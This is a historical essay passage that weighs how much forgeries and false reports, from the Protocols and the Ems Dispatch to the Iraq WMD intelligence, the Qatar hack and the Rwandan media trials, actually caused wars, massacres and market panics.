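The *Protocols*, which Glaeser used as an example, purport to be the minutes of a secret meeting of Jewish leaders. A St Petersburg newspaper, *Znamya*, printed the first known version in 1903. Its publisher, Pavel Krushevan, had helped incite the Kishinev pogrom a few months earlier without using the *Protocols*.

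It is still uncertain who compiled the text. In 1999 French magazines announced that the Russian researcher Mikhail Lepekhin had identified the compiler as Matvei Golovinskii, a journalist supposedly working for the tsarist secret police. Hagemeister recounts this sensation with some irony in *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*. The New York Review of Books still calls the compiler unidentified in its discussion of a much later book by the historian Richard Evans.

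The *Protocols* was certainly plagiarized. In 1920 *The Times* of London had suggested that it might be genuine. In August 1921 the paper's Constantinople correspondent, Philip Graves, showed that whole passages came from Maurice Joly's *Dialogue in Hell Between Machiavelli and Montesquieu*, a French satire of 1864. Joly's book attacks Napoleon III and isn't about Jews. The historian Norman Cohn later counted more than 160 borrowed passages, making up about two-fifths of the *Protocols*.

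Swiss Jewish organizations took several distributors of the text to court in Berne in 1934. The judge ruled the following year that it was a forgery and a plagiarism, and fined two of the defendants. An appeals court threw out the convictions in 1937, because the law on indecent literature did not cover political writing.

By the time of the Berne ruling, the correction had been available for fourteen years, and committed antisemites had found reasons to disregard it. Hitler wrote in *Mein Kampf* that the newspapers' claims that the *Protocols* were forged were "the surest proof that they are genuine". Goebbels noted in his diary that he thought the *Protocols* were forged but accepted their "inner" truth.

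Cohn made the classic case for the power of the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* in *Warrant for Genocide* (1967). He argued that the text came to dominate Hitler's thinking and gave the Nazis a justification for exterminating the Jews. He also described how officers of the anti-Bolshevik White armies circulated it among their troops during the Russian civil war. Soldiers and armed bands killed tens of thousands of Jews in those years, mainly in Ukraine.

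The Whites were only one of the forces that carried out pogroms. Nahum Gergel, who compiled figures on the Ukrainian pogroms in the 1920s, attributed about 17 percent of them to the Whites and about 40 percent to troops of the Ukrainian People's Republic. Red Army units also carried out some. These figures count pogroms, not deaths, and copies of the *Protocols* may have travelled beyond the White armies. But soldiers in several armies attacked Jews, including some whose commanders saw no value in a tsarist forgery, so the text probably made little difference to the pogroms as a whole.

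Later historians have doubted Cohn's claim about the Nazis too. *'Warrant for Genocide'?*, a Holocaust Memorial Day lecture by Evans (2019), reassessed how far the text had influenced Hitler and his followers. He returned to the subject in his book, which proves, according to The Arts Desk's review *Richard J Evans*, that Hitler and his circle made little use of the *Protocols*. However, the German Propaganda Archive at Calvin University, in its introduction to the Nazi party publisher's 1938 edition, describes Hitler, Goebbels and the propaganda system as taking the text seriously, even if most of them knew that its origins were dubious.

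Both accounts give the *Protocols* a smaller role than Cohn did. If Goebbels could believe in the conspiracy while dismissing the document, taking the document away would not have changed his mind. Cohn's defenders can reply that it had its effect earlier, around 1920, when Russian émigrés were bringing it to Munich and Hitler's ideas were still forming. That is possible, but the Holocaust began some twenty years later, after the Nazis had taken over a state and started a war. No archive can show what Hitler would have believed without the *Protocols*.

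### Indonesia, 1965

In Indonesia the army spread a false story and also directed much of the killing. Early on 1 October 1965 a group calling itself the September 30th Movement seized and killed six generals and a lieutenant, and hid the bodies in a disused well outside Jakarta. The army blamed the Indonesian Communist Party, then one of the largest communist parties in the world. General Suharto's forces shut down most newspapers, but the army's own papers kept printing. They reported that the killers had gouged out the generals' eyes, and soon added that Communist women had sexually mutilated them.

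Suharto had reason to know that this was false. On his orders, doctors had examined the bodies on the night of 4 October. They found bullet wounds, and injuries that probably came from rifle butts or the fall into the well, but no missing eyes or genitals. President Sukarno cited their findings in public in December, but by then the army dominated the press and the killing was far advanced. By mid-1966, soldiers and civilian militias had killed about half a million people. The political scientist Benedict Anderson first published the full autopsy reports in 1987.

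The historian John Roosa argues in *Pretext for Mass Murder* (2006) that army leaders had been waiting for an excuse to destroy the Communist Party, and that the September 30th Movement gave them one. In later work he stresses that many of the victims were already prisoners when they were killed. The mutilation stories may well explain why villagers joined manhunts, but they do much less to explain why guards took bound prisoners away by truck at night to be killed.

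In *The Killing Season* (2018), Geoffrey Robinson compares the regions and concludes that the army's decisions determined where and when people were killed. The stories spread across the country within weeks, but the killing started at different times. It began in Aceh in early October, in Central Java later that month, after para-commandos arrived, and on a large scale in Bali only in December, around the time troops landed. Far fewer people died in West Java, where commanders preferred mass arrests.

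His comparison is convincing about the army's role, but it doesn't show that the stories had no effect. The stories reached every region, so they could not explain differences between regions, just as diet could not in the phenylketonuria example. To isolate the text's effect, a historian would need a province where the army organized killings and nobody had heard about the mutilations. There was probably no such province, because the army brought its propaganda with it.

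### The Taiping tract

Liang Fa, a printer and one of the first Chinese Protestant preachers, published *Good Words to Admonish the Age* in 1832. It consists of Bible passages and sermons and urges readers to abandon idols and worship one God. It does not call for rebellion or other violence. Liang and his helpers gave away thousands of religious books and tracts, many of them to young men sitting the civil service examinations in Guangzhou.

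Hong Xiuquan, a village schoolteacher and civil service examination candidate, took a copy of a Christian tract in about 1836 and hardly looked at it. The next year he failed the examination again, fell ill and had visions in which an old man in heaven gave him a sword and told him to fight demons. In 1843, after failing once more, Hong read the tract carefully. He decided that the old man was God and that he himself was the younger brother of Jesus. He came to see China's Manchu rulers as demons as well.

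Most of this comes from accounts that Hong and his relatives gave later, when they had reason to embellish it. If the accounts are roughly right, the sword and the demons came from Hong's own mind, and he used the tract to interpret them. A censor would have found no incitement in the tract, and Hong's response was rare among its thousands of readers.

Hong's message spread slowly. His friend Feng Yunshan built a congregation in the hills of Guangxi, in southern China, among poor farmers who were already fighting their neighbors over land. The congregation clashed with government troops in 1850, and in January 1851 Hong proclaimed a Heavenly Kingdom. The war lasted until 1864 and killed at least 20 million people by most estimates, largely through famine and disease.

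The tract contained no false report that anyone could correct. The nearest thing to a correction came from Issachar Roberts, an American missionary who taught Hong for a couple of months in 1847 and declined to baptize him. Hong still held his beliefs when he returned to his followers.

Guangxi might well have had a rebellion without Liang's tract, since it had bandits, secret societies and hungry people, and other large revolts broke out in China in the same years. But a Christian kingdom that held Nanjing for eleven years would have been much less likely without it. The tract could have made an enormous difference, even though Liang wanted no such outcome and its wording had little to do with war.

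### Organized force behind the four texts

All four texts reached people who already had enemies, and in each case people then did extensive organizing. The force available at the start varied enormously. The Indonesian army had a national command, prisons and newspapers. In Bugesera, a mayor had militiamen and, if the soldier from Gako told the truth, a company of troops, though many residents also joined in. Liang Fa had only a few helpers, and the *Protocols* had no army behind them in 1903, though they had several later.

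Killing followed quickly where forces able to carry it out already existed, within about a day in Bugesera and within weeks in Indonesia. It is also hardest to attribute much of the harm to the text in these cases, because the people who spread it could have used another pretext. It is more plausible that Liang's tract changed history, since no one with an army was looking for a pretext to fight. But Hong and Feng then spent years gathering followers before the war began, and those followers had their own reasons for joining.

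## Official inquiries: false texts that moved governments and markets

A false text may need only a handful of readers if they include a cabinet minister who can start a war or a trading program that can sell shares, whereas Hong Xiuquan needed years to gather an army. Official investigators can also see more evidence than historians of massacres usually can. After the invasion of Iraq, American and British investigators read internal messages and questioned the officials who had sent them, which makes it possible to trace a false claim from one official to the next. But governments decide what an inquiry may examine. The American commission on Iraq's weapons could examine how the intelligence agencies had gone wrong, but not how politicians had used what the agencies told them.

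### The Ems Dispatch, July 1870

In July 1870 France objected to a plan to put Prince Leopold, a relative of King Wilhelm of Prussia, on the Spanish throne. Leopold's father withdrew the candidacy on 12 July. The French government then wanted a promise that nobody would ever revive it, and the next morning its ambassador, Vincent Benedetti, asked Wilhelm for one at the spa town of Ems. Wilhelm refused. One of his officials telegraphed an account to Otto von Bismarck, the head of the Prussian government, and let him decide whether to tell the press.

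Bismarck released a much shorter version. He cut the king's description of the conversation, in which Wilhelm had explained that he had no news yet and that his government was not involved. He also cut the king's reason for not seeing Benedetti again that day. A letter had arrived confirming Leopold's withdrawal, and Wilhelm had sent an aide to pass on the news and say he had nothing to add. Readers of the edited version learned only that the king had refused to receive the ambassador and had sent an aide to tell him so. Bismarck had invented almost nothing, and each sentence he released was close to the truth.

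A Berlin newspaper printed the edited Ems telegram on the evening of 13 July 1870, and Paris had it the next day. By 16 July the French army was mobilizing and the legislature had voted for war, which France declared on 19 July. The French government could have checked the telegram against the reports Benedetti had sent to Paris, which described no insult. Opposition deputies asked to see the dispatches before voting, but the majority refused.

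Bismarck claimed in his memoirs that he had edited the telegram to provoke the French, and wrote that he had known a war with France must come before Germany could unite. The historian William Langer, in *Bismarck as a Dramatist* (1961), doubted that the scene was as decisive as Bismarck made it out to be. France had also done much to bring on the war. Its foreign minister, the Duke of Gramont, had publicly threatened war on 6 July, and France demanded the guarantee after it had already got what it wanted.

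Yet the French ministers wavered on 14 July. They decided to mobilize, then considered proposing a European congress instead, and went back to favoring war that night after learning that Bismarck had sent his text to foreign governments. Without the dispatch, war would probably still have come within a few years, but probably not that week. The dispatch also helped make France the side that declared war, which made it easier for the south German states to join Prussia.

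### The Niger letters

The forged letters described a sale of 500 tons of uranium from Niger to Iraq. American analysts first read only summaries of the letters, so they could not spot a wrong letterhead or a bad signature. An allied intelligence service told the CIA about the supposed deal, and the agency circulated its first report on 15 October 2001 and a second on 5 February 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*.

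The fullest account of what happened next is the 2005 *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman. After Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more information, the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger to test the claim. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no such contract, but that an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations" in 1999, which he took to mean uranium. A Senate committee later found that Wilson's report made the deal more credible to most analysts, as The Washington Times (2004) reported.

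The letters themselves surfaced on 9 October 2002, when an Italian journalist gave them to the American embassy in Rome. That month, the State Department's intelligence bureau told other agencies that it seriously doubted the letters. The CIA officers who received copies neither kept them nor sent them to headquarters, and the agency's weapons analysts didn't obtain a set until months later. Meanwhile, the analysts kept answering questions about the deal without mentioning the doubts. In October, the CIA persuaded the White House to drop the claim from a speech. But President George W. Bush used it in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, attributing it to the British government, and no one in the intelligence agencies had asked him to remove it.

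The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) saw the letters in February and quickly recognized them as forgeries. Its staff compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, according to VOA. They found forged signatures, wrong titles and a meeting dated "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei told the UN Security Council on 7 March that the documents were "not authentic", according to Penketh (2003), *Baradei says US reports were false*. Four days later, the CIA did not dispute this in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), a note since declassified. The invasion began on 20 March. The CIA recalled its three reports in early April.

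The correction came before the war, from an authority that had the evidence, but it didn't stop the war. One reason is that the American nuclear case depended little on the letters. In the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment issued in October 2002, most American agencies based that case on Iraq's purchases of aluminum tubes, which they thought were for enriching uranium. The Department of Energy, which knew most about the subject, thought the tubes were probably for something else, and after the war investigators concluded that they were for rockets. The department still agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program, and it was the only agency that relied on the Niger reports to say so. Without the forgery, it might have dissented. However, one of its analysts told the commission that the department hadn't wanted to say before the war that Iraq was not rebuilding its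 program.

Lord Butler, who led a British review in 2004, concluded that the forged documents did not undermine Britain's own uranium claim, because the British government did not have them when it made its assessment. This clears the British of relying on them, but it doesn't show that Iraq had been trying to buy uranium. By June 2003 the CIA no longer thought there was enough other evidence to conclude that it had.

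### Curveball

The informant code-named Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum in Germany, did more damage. He claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. German intelligence officers questioned him but would not let the Americans do so. They passed his statements to the human intelligence service of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Officials there told the WMD Commission that their service was only a "conduit" and that analysts were responsible for judging the information. The analysts could determine that the plants he described would have worked, but they had no way to assess his credibility.

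American agencies had previously held that Iraq could have biological weapons. In October 2002 they said with "high confidence" that it had them, mainly because of Curveball. They cited several sources for the mobile plants, but besides Curveball, two had supplied only one report each, and another was an exile whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had identified as a fabricator in May 2002. Nobody attached that warning to the exile's original report, and by July analysts were using the report again. The WMD Commission observed that frequent items in the president's daily briefing could look like mounting confirmation even when they all came from one source.

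Plenty of people had doubts:

- In May 2000 an American officer who met Curveball noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English. The Germans had said he spoke none.
- In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route his trailers supposedly took. Analysts suggested that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites.
- In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators, though it still thought much of his story was true.
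- That autumn a German official told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be inventing things. He added that his service would deny this in public.

On 19 December 2002 one of the division's officers argued at a CIA meeting that the agency should not rely on Curveball, and the agency's biological weapons analyst argued just as hard that it should. The official who called the meeting regarded the analyst as the authority on the case, and his summary the next day played down the objections. The commission found that the criticism "grew less pointed when expressed in writing" and as it moved up the hierarchy. The division chief said he had personally warned the CIA's deputy director, and then its director, George Tenet, the night before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the Security Council on 5 February 2003. Tenet and his deputy denied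 it. Powell had spent days removing doubtful claims from his speech, but the commission found no evidence that anyone told him of the doubts about Curveball. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified records, Powell held up a vial of powder in the Council to show how little of a biological weapon could kill thousands.

After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret program began there. Travel records showed that he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers. The CIA first questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports in May. It suspected that he had lied to get asylum. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein.

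Curveball's story was subject to more checks than the Nairobi fax, and most of them took place. They failed because each office thought another was responsible for checking the man, and because analysts had a theory that let them explain away any objection. If the inspectors found nothing, the analysts reasoned, Iraq must have hidden its weapons well. It's hard to see what evidence would have changed their minds before the war.

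### Had the leaders already decided?

The British Iraq Inquiry (2016), led by Sir John Chilcot, found that Bush had decided on a policy of regime change at the end of 2001. The Niger claim was then a single report two months old, so it can't have produced the policy. Curveball's story was two years old by then, but it had not led anyone to invade.

Historians disagree about when Bush gave up on achieving regime change without an invasion. The historian Joseph Stieb reviews the debate in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023). Melvyn Leffler puts the decision in January 2003, after Iraq had failed to satisfy a new round of inspections, and thinks the government sincerely feared Iraq's weapons. Michael Mazarr believes it had committed itself irrevocably to Saddam's downfall by December 2001. Ahsan Butt argues that the weapons were a pretext for a war meant to restore America's reputation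 for power. Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, calls concern about them "at most a subsidiary motivator". Tenet, whose agency had vouched for the weapons, also doubted in his memoirs that they were the main cause of the war. New documents may not settle the debate, since Leffler and Butt have drawn opposite conclusions from the same letters by the British prime minister Tony Blair.

Whether Butt or Leffler is right, the United States would probably have invaded Iraq even if Curveball had kept quiet and nobody had forged the letters. If Butt is right, the government wanted a war and would have found other grounds. If Leffler is right, its fear rested on more than those two sources, including Iraq's past use of chemical weapons, the stocks Iraq had never accounted for and the shock of the September 11 attacks. Without the fabrications, though, officials could not have described the danger to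 others as confidently.

In Britain, Tony Blair wanted Parliament's approval for action against Iraq. His government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons on 24 September 2002 to "make the case", in the Iraq Inquiry's words. Blair wrote in the foreword that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The intelligence had not established this, and the Inquiry found that the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assessed intelligence for ministers, should have told him so. Earlier that year his foreign secretary, Jack Straw, had read a draft paper on Iraq and three other countries and complained that it did not quite show why Iraq was an exceptional threat. According to the Inquiry, neither Iraq's capabilities nor its intentions had changed much when the government began to focus on it.

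The dossier then became a standard for judging Iraq. When Iraq denied having the weapons it described, British officials took the denial as more evidence of concealment. The committee never examined the possibility that the weapons did not exist. It also did not review its judgments in February and March 2003, when the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, reported that Iraq was cooperating more. Fortune (2016) reported that Chilcot, when presenting his findings, said the flawed assessments "were not challenged and they should have been".

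On 18 March 2003 the House of Commons voted for war by 412 to 149. Many members had been undecided, so the government's claims may well have affected their votes. A defeat would probably have kept British troops out of the invasion but not prevented it, since the Inquiry found that the Americans alone had set its timing.

Robb and Silberman found no evidence that anyone had pressed American analysts to change their judgments, and Chilcot found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier. But the National Security Archive (2010) concludes from declassified papers that the two governments coordinated their assessments and sometimes removed points of disagreement, which made the threat look starker than the intelligence justified. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because analysts can reach a mistaken view without pressure and governments can then leave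 out the uncertainty when they present it.

### Qatar, 2017

Early on 24 May 2017, hackers posted false remarks by the emir of Qatar on the website and Twitter account of the state news agency. In the remarks, he appeared to support Iran, Israel, Hezbollah and Hamas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Qatari website, leading to diplomatic rift* (2017). Qatar's government immediately denied them, stating that they had "no basis whatsoever" (Government Communications Office, *GCO Statement Regarding Hacking of QNA and False Statement*). Reuters (2017) reported the same day that media in some neighboring states kept running the remarks after the denial. On 5 June, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt broke off relations with Qatar and closed their borders and airspace to it.

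It is still unclear who did it, and no government has published evidence that outsiders can check. Qatar's interior ministry announced that its investigators, helped by the FBI and Britain's National Crime Agency, had identified the sources of the attack, but Al-Bab (2017) noted that it gave no details. American investigators first suspected Russian hackers, according to a CNN story quoted by Snopes (2017). In July, *The Washington Post* cited unnamed US intelligence officials who blamed the UAE. According to Firstpost's summary of the story, they said that senior Emiratis had discussed the plan on 23 May, the day before the remarks appeared. The UAE called the report false. The officials reportedly didn't know whether the Emiratis had carried out the attack themselves or hired someone, according to IBTimes UK's *Who was behind the Qatar hack?*

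The quarrel began years before the hack. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain had withdrawn their ambassadors from Qatar for most of 2014, and a Reuters report in The Jordan Times described the 2017 break as a revival of that dispute over Qatar's alleged support for the Muslim Brotherhood. In late June, the four states demanded that Qatar shut down the broadcaster Al Jazeera, close a Turkish military base and reduce its ties with Iran, none of which would have been achieved by an apology for the emir's supposed remarks.

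Qatar's Government Communications Office, in *Qatar marks one year since QNA hack* (2018), called the remarks a pretext. This view serves Qatar's interests, but it fits the evidence well. If the American officials were right about the UAE, at least one of the four governments had arranged the deception and so can't have been fooled by it. The remarks may still have affected the timing, and they gave the public in those countries a reason to be angry. The dispute lasted until January 2021.

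The hackers made the remarks important by breaking into the one website where readers expected to find the emir's real statements.

### The Zinoviev letter, 1924

A famous forgery can seem powerful simply because the side it targeted lost. On 25 October 1924, four days before a British general election, the *Daily Mail* published a forged letter attributed to Grigory Zinoviev, the head of the Communist International in Moscow. In it, he appeared to urge British Communists to prepare for revolution and to support a treaty that the Labour government had negotiated with the Soviet Union. Labour lost the election, and for decades many of its supporters blamed the letter.

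The votes don't fit that story very well.

| Party | Vote share, 1923 | Vote share, 1924 | Seats, 1923 | Seats, 1924 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | 38% | 47% | 258 | 412 |
| Labour | 31% | 33% | 191 | 151 |
| Liberal | 30% | 18% | 158 | 40 |

Labour gained about a million votes but lost seats because the Liberal vote collapsed, mostly to the Conservatives' benefit. The Liberals were short of money and put up far fewer candidates than the year before. Labour's minority government had already lost the confidence of the Commons on 8 October, over a different matter.

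Gill Bennett, then the Foreign Office's chief historian, investigated the letter for the government in 1999 and returned to it in *The Zinoviev Letter* (2018). She concluded that it was almost certainly a forgery and that Labour would very probably have lost anyway, but she could not establish who wrote it. A smaller effect is still possible. Turnout rose from 71 to 77 percent, and the letter may have brought out some frightened Conservatives or hastened the Liberal collapse. There were no opinion polls to show voters' intentions as of 24 October.

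### Text that machines read

In most of these cases, officials had days or months to check a text, but trading programs react much faster. On 8 September 2008 a Florida newspaper's website linked to an old, undated article about United Airlines' 2002 bankruptcy. Google's news software listed it as new, and someone at an investment newsletter then put a summary on the Bloomberg terminals that traders use. United's shares fell by as much as 76 percent within minutes, before the exchange stopped trading.

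The article was accurate when it first appeared and became false only when a program gave it a new date. United denied the bankruptcy and trading resumed, but the shares ended the day 11 percent down. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2011), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, compared the share price with the price predicted from the rest of the market and found that it did not return to the normal range until the sixth trading session.

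On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The Dow Jones index fell by about 145 points in roughly two minutes, and the S&P 500 companies briefly lost some $136 billion in market value. AP journalists and the White House quickly denied the story, and prices recovered within minutes.

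Karppi and Crawford (2016), in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, connect the fall with software that scans social media for traders. Such software was certainly in use, but no public record shows how many of the sales came from programs that had processed the tweet, how many from people who had read it, and how many from programs that reacted only to falling prices. Programs of the last kind would have behaved like Granovetter's rioters, selling because others had sold.

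To make such a program sell, a text only has to come from a source the program treats as reliable and contain words it treats as bad news. It doesn't have to frighten or persuade anyone. In effect, people decided to sell when they wrote the program's rules, before they knew what the text would be. So people can also change the rules or halt trading altogether, as the exchange did with United's shares.

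### Bank runs and partly true fears

A false report that a bank is failing can cause a run that makes it fail. Banks lend out most of their deposits, so even a healthy one can fail if too many customers want their money at once. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained the logic in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). Even a depositor who doesn't believe the rumor should withdraw her money if she expects others to believe it, unless insurance protects her.

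In June 2014 Bulgarians began withdrawing their money from Corporate Commercial Bank, the country's fourth-largest, after media reports of shady deals and a feud between its main owner and a powerful politician. The central bank took control of the bank on 20 June and froze its deposits. A week later, anonymous e-mails and text messages warned people that other banks were in danger, and customers of First Investment Bank withdrew about 800 million leva (€400 million) in a single day. The authorities described this as a deliberate attack on the banking system, and police arrested several people. The European Commission then approved €1.7 billion in state support for Bulgarian banks, the withdrawals slowed, and First Investment Bank survived.

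The messages may have started the second run, but they reached people who could see that Corporate Commercial's customers were locked out of their accounts. Without that bank's collapse, the messages about the second bank might have had as little effect as most such messages do. Auditors later found an enormous shortfall in Corporate Commercial's books, so the suspicions about it were right, and the two runs should not both be attributed to rumors.

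The fears about Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank for technology companies, also had a real basis. On 8 March 2023 it announced it had lost $1.8 billion by selling securities and needed new capital. Its unrealized losses on other securities were nearly as large as its equity, and 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for another $100 billion by the following morning, when regulators closed the bank.

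*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) found that American banks that had attracted more tweets before the crisis lost more of their stock market value in March, even after the researchers accounted for uninsured deposits and losses on securities. The difference was greatest among banks that were weak on these measures. Tweets from the startup community, many of whose members were probably depositors, affected share prices especially quickly. This is good evidence that social media made the panic worse, but share prices are only an indirect measure of withdrawals, and frightening news can affect both tweets and prices.

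*Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (2024), by Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, uses records of payments between banks to identify 22 banks that suffered runs that month. Large depositors, such as companies, seem to have been responsible, rather than small savers. The banks with runs tended to be weak, but many equally weak banks had none, which suggests that depositors were also reacting to each other. They could do that through private messages or telephone calls as well as tweets. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed a combination of social media, closely connected depositors and fast electronic withdrawals, but did not estimate how much each contributed. A rumor did not create the bank's losses, though the bank might have survived longer if its customers had known less about one another's fears.

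### Texts that create a decision and texts that excuse one

How people act after a correction is often the best clue to what a text did. The traders who sold on the false tweet had no other reason to sell, and the market recovered once they learned the truth. People who go ahead with a decision after its stated reason has been discredited probably had another reason. Qatar's neighbors, for example, broke off relations twelve days after the denial.

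This test fails when an action is hard to reverse. Customers who have drained a bank of its deposits can't easily save it by returning their money a week later, and a government that had mobilized its army in 1870 could not simply send the soldiers home. The test can also mislead when the readers are sincere. The CIA's analysts dismissed repeated objections to Curveball because they believed him, but an outside observer might have thought they needed an excuse.

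Readers' preparations before a text arrived can therefore help explain how they used it. On 2 August 1914, German newspapers reported that French aircraft had bombed railway lines near Nuremberg. Germany cited the supposed attack when it declared war on France the next day. Someone had already found the report to be false, but a railway office failed to pass on the correction. German troops had entered Luxembourg before the declaration, under a years-old plan for attacking France. Although the report apparently began as an honest mistake, Germany still used it as a pretext for war.

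The same text can also justify a decision one reader has already made and lead another reader to make it. Bush had chosen regime change before most of the claims about Iraq's weapons became public, while many members of the British Parliament knew of those claims when they made up their minds. Leaders who have already decided on a war may still need the consent of people who are undecided, and a false text may affect those people most.

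## Court records: when judges found that words caused killing

The inquiries into Iraq's weapons traced how a false text passed from office to office. A criminal trial can similarly trace how words led to a massacre, because prosecutors have to connect a particular speech or broadcast with a particular crime, and defense lawyers can cross-examine the witnesses. But judges only have to decide whether the accused is guilty, so they don't estimate how many people would have lived if he had kept quiet.

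### Incitement and instigation

Direct and public incitement to genocide is a crime even if nobody obeys. According to the ICTR's *Summary of Judgement* (2007), the crime is complete as soon as someone speaks, broadcasts or publishes the words. Instigation is a way of taking part in another person's crime, so that person must actually commit one. The ICTR appeals judges defined it as prompting someone to commit an offense, where the prompting was "a factor substantially contributing" to what that person did. If a man calls on a stadium full of people to exterminate their neighbors and everyone ignores him, he is guilty of incitement but not of instigation.

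Neither crime requires prosecutors to prove that the violence would not have happened without the words. A speaker can therefore be guilty of instigating a massacre that would have killed just as many people without him. Instigation does require that the words contributed "substantially" to the crime, but the judges have not quantified that term.

### Nuremberg

The trial of the leading Nazis in 1945 and 1946 came before these definitions, and two of the defendants were propagandists. One of them, Julius Streicher, published the antisemitic weekly *Der Stürmer* from 1923 to 1945, according to the International Military Tribunal's *Nuremberg Judgment* (1946). The judges acquitted him of conspiring to wage aggressive war, convicted him of crimes against humanity and sentenced him to death.

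The Nuremberg judges wrote that Julius Streicher had "infected the German mind with the virus of anti-Semitism", and noted that his paper, *Der Stürmer*, reached a circulation of 600,000 in 1935. This was a causal claim about a whole nation, and they did not try to identify a killer who had read the paper. They gave more weight to what he wrote during the war, when he kept calling for the extermination of the Jews even though, they found, he knew it was happening.

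The Insider's *Gallows for a Propagandist* describes Streicher's death sentence as punishment for promoting genocidal ideology, not for taking part in genocide. That is a fair account of the conviction, but he did more than write. The International Military Tribunal found that he had run the boycott of Jews in April 1933 and was responsible for demolishing the Nuremberg synagogue in 1938.

Hans Fritzsche, a popular radio commentator, became head of the Propaganda Ministry's radio division in 1942. He told his listeners that the Jews had caused the war. The judges acquitted him, over the Soviet judge's dissent, because he had not urged anyone to persecute or exterminate Jews and there was no evidence that he knew about the extermination. He had also tried twice to get *Der Stürmer* banned. The judges thought he had aimed to rouse support for the war. He had broadcast false news, but the prosecution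 had not proved that he knew it was false.

The judges reached different verdicts on Streicher and Fritzsche because of what each man had called for and what he knew. Fritzsche may well have influenced more Germans than Streicher did, but the judges did not compare the two men's effects.

### The Media Case

The Rwanda tribunal tried three men together. Ferdinand Nahimana had helped found RTLM after leaving the state information office. Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, a lawyer, also helped found the station and was a leader of the CDR, an extremist Hutu party with its own militia. Hassan Ngeze owned and edited *Kangura*. In December 2003 the trial judges convicted all three of genocide, conspiracy, incitement, and extermination and persecution as crimes against humanity. They sentenced Nahimana and Ngeze to life in prison. Barayagwiza received 35 years instead of life because the tribunal had earlier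 violated his rights.

The genocide began after someone shot down President Habyarimana's plane on 6 April 1994. The trial judges accepted that his death was the trigger, but wrote that the radio station RTLM, the newspaper *Kangura* and the CDR were "the bullets in the gun". They had stronger evidence for RTLM, which had named people on air who were later murdered. For *Kangura*, they conceded that the evidence did not establish a specific link with later events. They relied instead on witnesses who had perceived a link, and concluded that the paper had whipped Hutu "into a killing frenzy".

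In their ruling of 28 November 2007, the appeals judges examined the killings one at a time. They found four cases in the trial judgment where RTLM had denounced the victims before 6 April and the victims had later died. In two of these cases, the deaths were poorly proved. The evidence that a man's three children had died came second-hand from the historian Jean-Pierre Chrétien, whom the prosecution had called as an expert, not an eyewitness. The only evidence for the murder of a regional medical director was a short passage in a book.

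The other two victims were Charles Shamukiga and Daniel Kabaka. RTLM had mentioned Shamukiga since December 1993, and soldiers of the Presidential Guard killed him on 7 April. It had mentioned Kabaka since mid-March, and gendarmes killed him a few days after the genocide began. The appeals judges called the link with the early broadcasts "tenuous" because so much time had passed that other events might have led to the murders, and because nobody had shown that the killers had heard the broadcasts. The Presidential Guard may well have had its own reasons for choosing Shamukiga.

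The judges upheld the link between RTLM's broadcasts after 6 April and killings. RTLM read out a car's license number and announced that the car was carrying Inkotanyi, a name for the RPF's fighters. Men at a roadblock then killed Désiré Nsunguyinka, who was in the car, along with his wife, his sister and his brother-in-law. The broadcast gave the killers information they could use immediately. But Rwandan identity cards stated their holders' ethnic group, so the family might not have got past the roadblock even without the broadcast.

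Other broadcasts influenced what the victims did. On 11 April, RTLM told Tutsi who had fled to go home, saying that there would be a search for guns and that anyone absent would lose their house. This broadcast could lead to deaths even if the killers did not hear or believe it. Several neighbors of one witness went back and died that day.

These are probably the best-documented examples of a broadcast contributing to individual murders. However, the finding faced little challenge on appeal. Nahimana did not seem to dispute that the later broadcasts had contributed to genocide, and Barayagwiza denied it without giving any arguments. One example is a priest who died 11 days after RTLM named him. That gap might have troubled the judges more if his case had been contested.

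The tribunal could convict people only for what they did in 1994, and *Kangura* did not appear between 6 April and 17 July, when most of the killing took place. The appeals judges thought there was "probably a link" between the paper and the genocide, but not enough evidence that the issues from early 1994 had contributed substantially to it. They still upheld Ngeze's conviction for incitement, because three articles in those issues, two of which he wrote, had directly called for genocide.

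| Text | Instigated genocide, 2003 ruling | Instigated genocide, 2007 ruling | Direct incitement, 2007 ruling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTLM before 6 April 1994 | Yes | Not proved | No |
| RTLM after 6 April 1994 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in some programs |
| *Kangura* | Yes | Not proved for the 1994 issues | Yes, in some 1994 articles |

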